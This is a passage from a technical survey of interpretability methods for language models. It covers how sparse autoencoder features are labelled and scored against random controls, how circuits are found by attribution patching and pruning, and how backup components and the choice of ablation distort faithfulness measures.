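This does not prove that the model ignores the feature. At least nine others separated failures from successes almost as strongly, and when Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts with four other random seeds, a different feature ranked first each time. Several features probably carry the same signal, in which case removing one would leave the signal in the others. The damage might also have occurred before layer 8. To rule out these possibilities, researchers would have to remove the shared signal from all the features and from the error,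 since information missing from the features may still reach the output through the error, and vice versa.

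## Describing features by their strongest activations, with random controls

The "keys" feature in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's experiment has an automatic label about encryption keys, but on their prompts it responded to keys that one person gives to another. A label based on a feature's strongest examples can fit those examples but not most of the other text that activates the feature.

### How a feature gets its label

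Researchers find a feature's strongest examples by running the language model on a large collection of text and recording the feature's coefficient at every token. Because an SAE can have millions of features, another language model usually reads the examples and writes a description of each feature, such as "sentiment terms" or "math expressions".

A language model can also score the descriptions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) explains three methods. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, the scorer uses the description to predict the feature's strength at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Detection and fuzzing take less compute. In detection, the scorer picks out the passages that contain an activating token.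 In fuzzing, the scorer distinguishes passages with the activating tokens marked from passages with other tokens marked.

A high correlation between predicted and actual activations can hide many missed activations. Suppose that in a 1,000-token text, a feature has a coefficient of 10 on ten tokens, 1 on another hundred, and 0 on the rest. If the scorer predicts the ten strong activations exactly and 0 everywhere else, the correlation is 0.96, although the description misses 100 of the 110 active tokens. Detection and fuzzing avoid this problem only if the test includes weak activations.

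### What the strongest examples leave out

If a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, we can sort the tokens by coefficient, divide them into ten bands of 100, and check how often the label fits in each band.

| Band, strongest first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 98% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 35% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 7% |

Ten examples drawn at random from the top band have an 82% chance of all fitting the label, so the label will probably look perfect. Across all ten bands, it fits 42% of the 1,000 cases.

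A test that uses only strong examples would miss this. In a hypothetical detection test, half the passages activate the feature, and the label also fits 2% of the inactive passages. A scorer that follows the label exactly would be 98% accurate if the active passages came from the top band, but 70% accurate if they came from all ten bands.

Counting every case equally may understate how much of the feature's effect the label covers, since strong activations add more to the residual stream. If the average coefficient falls evenly from 10 in the first band to 1 in the last, the cases that fit the label account for 58% of the feature's total activation. This percentage measures influence only if the output is equally sensitive to the feature in every case.

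The 580 exceptions could be interference, which the label should not cover, or a second concept that shares the feature. The label could also be too narrow, as "encryption keys" would be for a feature that responds to every kind of key. To find out whether the exceptions matter, researchers would have to ablate the feature on just those tokens.

### Evidence on weaker activations

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described an early version of the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They examined individual neurons, and directions that combine several neurons, in BERT, an early Google language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in one dataset often suggested a simple concept, but the top sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of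 sentences in any one dataset, and recommended testing a description on several datasets. Checking weaker activations in the original dataset might not have revealed the problem.

Weak activations matter less for some features than for others. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the strong activations of a feature for Arabic script were almost all on Arabic text, while its weak ones were less specific. Arabic text still accounted for most of the feature's total activation. Bricken and colleagues argued that strong activations are the most important to interpret correctly because they affect the model's predictions most.

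In other cases, the weaker activation is the relevant one. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One feature they grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A label based on its top examples would probably mention synergy but not Jordan. Suppressing the whole group strongly affected the answer, though this does not show how much that one feature contributed.

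Ameisen and colleagues say that a feature's weak activations often correspond to several unrelated concepts. When they average the connection between two features over many texts, they therefore weight each case by how active the receiving feature is, which reduces the influence of weak activations without discarding them.

The researchers could check their labels unusually thoroughly on addition, because they could run every problem from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plot where each feature was active. From ordinary text examples, they had labeled one feature "sum ends in 5", when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 42 + 33. They also had trouble telling whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were just common in the text. They suspect that such mistakes are worse for features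 related to refusing requests, where no one can list every possible input.

### Tests that cover the whole range

Several recent methods deliberately sample weak activations. *DECODE* (2026) divides a feature's activating examples into four groups by strength and takes five from each. For the ten-band feature, the label would fit about eight of the 20 examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses examples from every quartile to write and test descriptions, and adds up to ten top examples for the writing. It also tests each description on passages where the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active, which is harder than testing on random inactive passages. The description "legal text" would distinguish passages that activate a contract law feature from most random passages, but not from passages that activate a criminal law feature.

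Equal groups of activations can contain equal numbers of examples or cover equal ranges of strength. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses four bands of equal width, with five test passages from each. Even if 90% of a feature's activations fall in the weakest band, that band supplies only a quarter of these passages. This design shows whether a label works at each strength, but the overall score would not measure the share of activations that the label fits. The paper also includes ten near misses, where the feature almost activates.

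Explaining a feature from only its top examples remains common. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which argues that most of the variation in interpretability scores comes from choices in the pipeline, writes each explanation from a feature's ten highest-activating sentences. The test data can also contain structural shortcuts that let a scorer do well while ignoring the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) looks for these shortcuts. For instance, if the activating token always came at the end of a passage, a scorer could identify it by position alone.

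A label can also fit every activation and still apply to a lot of text on which the feature is inactive. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this by generating new passages that should activate a feature and counting how many do. Eight features had interpretability scores above 0.9 but were not active on any of their generated passages. Three of the eight may have been inactive because their passages began immediately with the text meant to activate the feature. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) that rewording a passage can also make features inactive.

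### The thresholded-neuron baseline

Researchers can also set weak activations to zero, so that the explanation contains only the cases that are easy to describe. Ameisen and colleagues did this to a model's own neurons, as a baseline for their new features. They set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero and measured, for a range of thresholds, how interpretable the remaining activity was and how much of the original computation it reproduced.

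Neurons looked more interpretable as the threshold rose, but explained less of the model. This loss comes entirely from setting activations below the threshold to zero. Without a threshold, the neurons would reproduce the model exactly, because they are its own parts.

Discarding many weak activations can add up to a large loss. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 4, another has 2, and three more have 1 each. If all five add to the residual stream along perpendicular unit vectors, the squared length of their sum is 16 + 4 + 3 = 23. A threshold of 1.5 removes 3 of this, or 13%. If the three weak neurons instead share one direction, still perpendicular to the other two, they add a component of length 3. The squared length is then 16 + 4 + 9 = 29, and the same threshold removes 9 of this, or 31%.

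Ameisen and colleagues compared the neurons with transcoders, networks that use sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Both cross-layer and ordinary transcoders offered a much better trade-off than neurons at any threshold, reconstructing the MLP outputs more accurately for the same interpretability score.

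The transcoders also discard information. In an 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly demanding, since they included only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

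The comparison is good evidence that learned features are a better way to simplify a model than keeping its most active neurons. It is less convincing evidence that weak neuron activations carry information specific to each input, because replacing them with their averages instead of zeros might have done less damage. The comparison also relies on automated interpretability scores, which can be high even for features of an untrained model.

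### Guided backpropagation

Researchers studying image classifiers had already found that clean explanations could be misleading. One way to explain a classifier's output is to compute the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel, which shows how a small change in that pixel would affect the score. The resulting maps are often noisy. In 2014, Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation, which gives much cleaner maps by setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass.

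These negative gradients are part of the calculation. Suppose a pixel x feeds two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, each equal to max(x, 0), and the class score is 2h₁ − 3h₂. When x is positive, the true gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, so making the pixel brighter lowers the score. Guided backpropagation removes the −3 and gives a gradient of +2.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed nearly the same when the higher layers were random, even though the network could no longer classify images. The guided backpropagation maps largely traced edges in the image, so they still looked like sensible explanations.

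### SAEs on randomly initialized transformers

Heap and colleagues applied the same test to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained more SAEs on versions of the models with random weights. In two of these versions, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random values of the same mean and variance, though one of the two kept the trained token embeddings. A third version used the model's weights from before training.

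The control was the trained model with every token given a new random embedding each time it appeared, so even repeats of the same word had unrelated embeddings. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, features of the random versions scored noticeably lower than those of the trained model. The small-model result fits earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

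The structure of the text survives in a network with random weights. If an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same few features active. An SAE can therefore find features for individual words in an untrained network. Real transformers also have nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve sparse structure and may add to it. They do not settle which effect explains the results for Pythia.

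They also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to ten tokens has an entropy of 2.3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. The scores had not reflected this difference. But Heap and colleagues computed entropy from each feature's strongest examples, so this comparison also leaves out weak activations.

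The paper prompted a forum discussion titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. One commenter argued that single-token features explain the similar scores, since "activates on this word" is the easiest kind of description to test. The commenter also pointed out that an SAE on a trained model can find features for a token's position in the text, which would not appear in a random model. Another commenter was willing to bet that good SAE features from random models are much worse than those from trained ones.

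These replies are compatible with the paper, which does not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one. The entropy results support the single-token explanation. An SAE's average feature score is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned anything interesting, but a feature that responds to the same idea in many different words is harder to attribute to the text alone.

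### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and trained the SAE normally. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead uses a trained language model and fixes parts of the SAE at random values. It also tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known.

The artificial activations combine 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the right number of features and the right average number active. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. But JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK SAEs recovered 43%, which rose to 99.9% when every feature was equally common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly wrong features,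 at least when features overlap this heavily.

The paper's experiments on real activations used SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared normal SAEs with three restricted kinds. A frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random feature directions throughout training. A soft-frozen-decoder SAE can turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees. A frozen-encoder SAE keeps its random reading directions and learns only the cutoffs and the decoder.

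The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active features. Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
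| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the restricted SAEs match the trained ones, but the probing score there comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. No single restricted SAE does as well as the trained one on every measure. Across two Gemma layers and one Llama layer, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance. But the gaps are often small, which weakens these scores as evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

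To measure interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. They then tested each description on 50 passages that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 that did not. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained one.

The soft-frozen SAE is not fully random, because training can turn its directions partway toward true features. If a feature's random starting direction u and a true feature direction f are perpendicular unit vectors, training can move the learned direction to 0.8u + 0.6f, which has an overlap of 0.6 with f. By the paper's calculation, a random starting direction has almost no chance of being within 37 degrees of a given true feature, but partial overlap may be enough for a good score. However, limiting the turn to about 18 degrees, which allows less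 overlap, lowered the editing score only to 0.68.

More importantly, the encoder, not the decoder, determines when a feature is active, and the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder. Labels describe when features are active, so its high interpretability score does not show that random activation patterns are easy to interpret. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a more direct test. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. So some random directions in a trained model do get reasonable labels, but far fewer than a score of 0.88 might suggest.

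One objection to these controls is that SAE features may be meaningful in groups even if individual directions are not. The researchers tested this by probing with five features at a time. The fully trained SAE scored 0.85 and the best restricted one 0.80, a slightly larger gap than with one feature. They consider this only marginal evidence for the trained SAE.

The original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, drew a stronger conclusion about SAEs. The current version presents the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of the method. It recommends training all three restricted versions alongside any proposed SAE and reporting the gap on each measure.

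*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses random dictionaries as a baseline for the similarity between SAEs trained from different random starts, because any two large dictionaries contain some similar directions by chance. In runs with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between the SAEs' feature directions was still within 1.5% of chance level.

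### Labels and effects

Even a label that fits every activation doesn't show what removing the feature would do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activations and outputs on ordinary text generally don't determine this effect. If x₂ is 0.2 on every input in the earlier two-coordinate example, the outputs 20·x₂ − x₁ and 4 − x₁ are always equal, so no statistic from ordinary inputs can distinguish them. Yet setting x₂ to zero lowers the first by 4 and leaves the second unchanged.

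In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their results, but the pattern held more widely. Across four model-SAE pairs, predictions from a linear probe got the direction of a feature's effect right in 17–35% of the ablations that had any effect, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the model's gradients.

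## Pruning circuits by attribution score

Gradients predict the effects of single features well, and calculating them for every part of a network at once takes little compute, so most automated methods for finding circuits use them to score the parts and decide which to keep. These methods leave the rest out of the explanation, including parts that matter but get a low score.

### From a network to a circuit

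To find a circuit, researchers first describe the model as a graph. Its nodes can be attention heads (units that move information between tokens), MLP blocks, single neurons or SAE features. Components pass information through the residual stream, so the graph has an edge from every component to every later one. For Gemma 2 2B, a graph of attention heads and MLP blocks has 234 nodes, while a graph of MLP neurons has 239,616.

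Researchers also need a task with pairs of prompts. The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), used in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's experiment, in which the model has to name Mary as the person John gave a drink to. The corrupted prompt has different names, so the correct answer changes or disappears. Researchers usually measure success by the margin, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name.

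The direct way to choose a circuit's parts is to ablate them one at a time. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a 2023 method that starts at the output and works backward. It replaces the signal on each edge with its value from the corrupted prompt and permanently deletes the edge if the output barely changes. Testing each edge requires another run of the model, so the search is slow for large models.

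### The first-order score

Attribution scores estimate all these effects together. Let a be a part's activation on the original prompt, a + δ its activation on the corrupted one, and M the output measure. Taylor's theorem gives the effect of patching the part:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

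score = ∇M·δ

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores an edge by multiplying δ, the change in the sending component's output, by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes to compute δ for all components and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

The score is exact when the output is linear. In the earlier example with output 20·x₂ − x₁, setting x₂ = 0.2 to zero gives a score of 20 × (−0.2) = −4, which is the true effect. But suppose the output is M = 2a − a², where a is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the score is zero because the gradient, 2 − 2a, is zero at a = 1.

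EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts' token embeddings. In the example, if a changes in proportion to the embeddings, the gradients at five points are 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 1.2. The score is then −1.2, close to the true effect of −1. Relevance patching (RelP) instead changes the backward pass, for instance by treating attention patterns as constants.

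Another option is to add the second-order term, which in this example is exactly −1. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that this term depends on how the rest of the network responds and hardly at all on the curvature of the patched part's activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on local curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

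Computing the full term takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. To save time, they correct only parts whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order score. They also flag any part that scores exactly zero, since it can still have an effect of any size.

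### Choosing what to keep

Once every edge has a score, a threshold keeps all edges above a fixed value, so the circuit's size can vary, while top-n selection keeps a fixed number. JumpReLU and TopK differ in a similar way. Neither rule guarantees that the chosen edges connect the input to the output. Greedy selection ensures that they do by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edges that lead into the circuit so far. Attribution graphs instead select nodes by their total influence on the output along all paths.

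Researchers also have to decide how to treat negative scores. Suppose four edges add +5, +3, −4 and +1 to the output, for a total of 5. A circuit made of the two edges with the largest absolute scores, +5 and −4, outputs 1, while a circuit made of the two with the highest signed scores, +5 and +3, outputs 8. Ranking by signed score finds the edges that help most with the task, but the resulting circuit can outperform the model it is supposed to explain.

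Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, compared several remedies. They reserved a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and filled the rest with the edges whose scores had the largest absolute values. They also recomputed the scores on ten resampled datasets and found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI, and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on a multiple-choice task, had scores that changed sign between datasets.

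Their third remedy replaced the greedy search with integer programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. This raised the totals substantially but barely improved faithfulness. On test data, their best combinations of methods beat greedy selection in only four of six model-task pairs on each of two faithfulness measures, mostly by small amounts. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the scores don't match the edges' true importance. Even accurate scores for single edges might not help much, because the edges' effects aren't additive.

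Edge pruning accounts for these interactions by choosing all the edges together. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, then adjusts the numbers by gradient descent to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's while pushing most of them to zero. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) compares it with EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of the edges deleted. EAP took 4 seconds to find a circuit with a margin of 3.13. Edge pruning took 2,921 seconds and reached 3.48. Removing only the lowest-scoring edges with EAP and then applying edge pruning took 1,579 seconds and reached 3.42.

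At this sparsity, EAP pruned some of the S-inhibition heads, which stop other heads from copying the repeated name. These heads work together, and each has a low score on its own. The hybrid method kept them because its initial threshold was loose. Gu and colleagues tested the method on only one task and one small model.

### Parts that matter but score zero

Suppose the output is max(a, b), with a = b = 1. Setting either one alone to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Ablating them one at a time therefore gives each a score of zero. ACDC would delete whichever it tested first and then keep the other.

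If a is 1.01 instead of 1, the gradient attributes the whole output to a and none to b, although ablating a lowers the output by only 0.01. A circuit containing only a reproduces the intact model's output perfectly but wrongly implies that the model will fail without a.

Gradients can also miss both parts. Let the output be a + b − ab, again with a = b = 1. Both gradients are zero, and so are both single-ablation effects, yet removing both parts lowers the output from 1 to 0. The entire effect comes from the second-order term that multiplies the two changes. Zhang and Wang's correction leaves out such terms because it treats each part separately, and the compute needed to calculate them all grows with the square of the number of parts. Integrated gradients work better here because each gradient averages ½ along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so each part gets half the credit.

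Patching clean activations into the corrupted run can also reveal redundant parts. If a and b are both zero on the corrupted prompt, restoring either one brings max(a, b) back to 1. But it misses parts that work only together. If the output is min(a, b), restoring one part alone has no effect, even though ablating either one removes the output.

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy on IOI, where three "name mover" heads help write the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) found that ablating all three lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss by increasing their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

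Gong and colleagues prove that a part's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They therefore ablate each remaining head with and without the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. This identified the eight backups with an AUC of 0.941. Single ablation scored 0.603 and attribution patching 0.650. EAP-IG scored 0.581 in this real model, only slightly better than chance, although integrated gradients assign credit correctly in the a + b − ab example.

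The method requires researchers to know which primary heads to remove. It is also less well supported outside this circuit. In twelve tests covering four mechanisms, its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with each head's share of the repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components don't switch on when another part fails, but respond to its signal all the time. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models, by gradually changing the signal of a few neurons that carry much of the answer. Let λ be 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it takes its value for the opposite answer. Within this range, they found that a later part's contribution to the correct answer was approximately

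E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is a constant and γ is the part's response to the signal. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had a reliably nonzero γ, and it was negative for 52. If own = 2 and γ = −2, for instance, the part contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 when the signal is gone. Its zero score comes from two influences that cancel, even though the part is connected to the answer. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the rule, all with negative γ.

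Single ablations also miss features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) studied features of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Thousands of features were active on a prompt, but on average only about 185 in Gemma and 255 in Llama had a nonzero effect when ablated one at a time. The paper attributes this to redundancy and compensation. Rounding may also contribute, since low-precision arithmetic can turn very small effects into zeros.

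Many of the other features may be irrelevant, but some appear to matter. On IOI in Gemma, keeping the 200 features with the largest single-ablation effects gave a KL divergence of 0.76 from the full model. Those 200 should include most of the features that have any effect when ablated alone. Keeping the top 200 by gradient score instead gave a KL divergence of 0.52, which suggests that the gradient ranking includes useful features whose removal alone changes nothing.

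To find features that work together, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the output two features recover jointly, minus what each recovers alone. This synergy is +1 when both features are necessary, as in min(a, b), and −1 when either is enough, as in max(a, b). They used positive synergy to move up features ranked just below the selection cutoff. With 50 features, this lowered the KL divergence on IOI from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma and from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama. With 200 features, it made no difference. They did not use negative synergy, which can indicate that features back each other up.

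Some circuits seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports deleting a circuit for animacy from four models and running EAP-IG again on what remained. The best replacement circuit had a faithfulness of 0.0004. This makes a second compact circuit unlikely, but redundancy spread over many edges could still exist. EAP-IG may also have missed a backup, since it was poor at finding the known ones in GPT-2.

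### Faithfulness and the choice of ablation

The original IOI study measured faithfulness more simply than Marks and colleagues did, with the ratio

faithfulness = average margin of the circuit / average margin of the full model

and reported 87%. It kept the circuit's attention heads at the token positions where they were supposed to matter, and replaced the other head outputs with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names.

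*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows how much this figure depends on the procedure. The original researchers had described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which left some edges outside the circuit intact. Ablating the excluded edges instead, at the specified token positions, gave a median well over 100%. Ablating at every token position or using activations from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the scores. Computing the averages from more prompts raised the scores.

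The score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the margins first gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. On the real data, averaging the ratios also gave much higher figures. The average hid wide variation between prompts, as it did in the AI Safety Camp team's tests, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

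Sometimes no single kind of ablation is correct, because the choice partly defines the task. The reanalysis illustrates this with a tiny transformer whose program is known exactly. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This edge matters under zero ablation but not when its value comes from another input, like x₂ in the earlier example when it is always 0.2, so only zero ablation puts it in the circuit. Three search methods that had seemed unable to recover the true circuit recovered it perfectly when the reference circuit used the same kind of ablation as the search. For IOI, zero ablation includes the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all, while replacing activations with their average over similar prompts tests only how the model chooses between names.

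Zero ablation can even strengthen a signal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for true statements and 2 for false ones. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, zeroing it for a true statement gives λ = −5, which is five times as far from the midpoint as the neuron's usual value for a false statement. Zeroing it for a false statement gives λ = +5, making its signal for "false" five times as strong. Replacing the activation with the average, 2.5, gives λ = 0 in both cases. Two studies could therefore both report ablating this neuron but have changed the model in very different ways.

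### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass these tests without describing how a model does a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) checks whether circuits stay the same across examples of a task and differ between tasks. It uses five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a question about the colors of objects, and two sets of science questions.

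For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of parts by attribution score. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. They then made three measurements:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by zeroing the circuit instead of a random set of similar parts, as a fraction of the model's original accuracy.
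- The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by zeroing the task's own circuit, minus the average loss from zeroing the other tasks' circuits.

The table gives the median for reuse and the mean for the other two.

| Parts and scoring method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
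| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples, but removing the circuit for one task hurt performance on other tasks almost as much as on that task. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but only a small fraction of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

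The parts included in a circuit depended more on the scoring method than on the task. On a scale from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical), the circuits of heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23.

Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads was an attention sink, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task. Li and Subramani suggest that these components do general work that every task needs. To look for task-specific components, they compared tasks in pairs and zeroed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. This usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit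 contained those components. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

The results for the two Gemma models are partly due to size. A circuit with 10% of Gemma 2 2B's components has 24 of them, and the model has 26 MLP blocks. EAP-IG fills nearly the whole circuit with MLP blocks on every task, so the circuits inevitably overlap. This also leaves too few MLP blocks outside the circuit for a random control with the same mix of components, which makes the necessity scores hard to interpret. Circuits in the Llama and Qwen models have more room to vary, and the components shared by two tasks made up 45–49% of their combined circuits, compared with 83% and 88% in the Gemma models.

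Necessity also varied by task. It was low for Boolean logic, on which most of the models did only somewhat better than chance. Zeroing the neuron circuit for IOI did not affect IOI accuracy.

### Feature circuits with a fixed error

Li and Subramani tested whether SAE features combine the consistency of large components with the specificity of neurons. They used Gemma 2 2B, with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 features after each of the 26 layers. With EAP-IG, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while heads and MLP blocks had at least 91% reuse on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from the addition task, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, close to the 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits contained an average of 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons in neuron circuits. Larger SAEs, with about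 65,000 features, did not increase reuse on the three tasks tested.

On the IOI task, keeping only the features that recur across examples discarded the features that select the correct name. Zeroing the 256 features common to at least half the examples left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

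These circuits also leave out the SAEs' reconstruction errors. On the task prompts, FVU ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. Li and Subramani computed each error on the original prompt and added it back unchanged in every test, so information could bypass the features, as it can with Marks and colleagues' error nodes. Ablating a feature in an early layer would normally change the errors in later layers, but these fixed errors could restore part of the lost signal. The features' measured effects may therefore be too small.

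## Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Li and Subramani added fixed reconstruction errors back to the model but left them out of the circuit. Attribution graphs also hold the errors fixed but include them as nodes, so researchers can measure how much of an answer comes from unexplained parts. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, developed this method in 2025 and used it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

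### Cross-layer transcoders

An SAE splits the activation at one point in a model into features. To work out how one feature affects another in a later layer, researchers have to follow the signal through the MLPs in between. MLP neurons are nonlinear, so the first feature's effect depends on everything else the neurons receive. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output directly from its input.

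In the cross-layer version, let x_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ the output of that layer's MLP. The coefficients of the layer's features are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

and the predicted output is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

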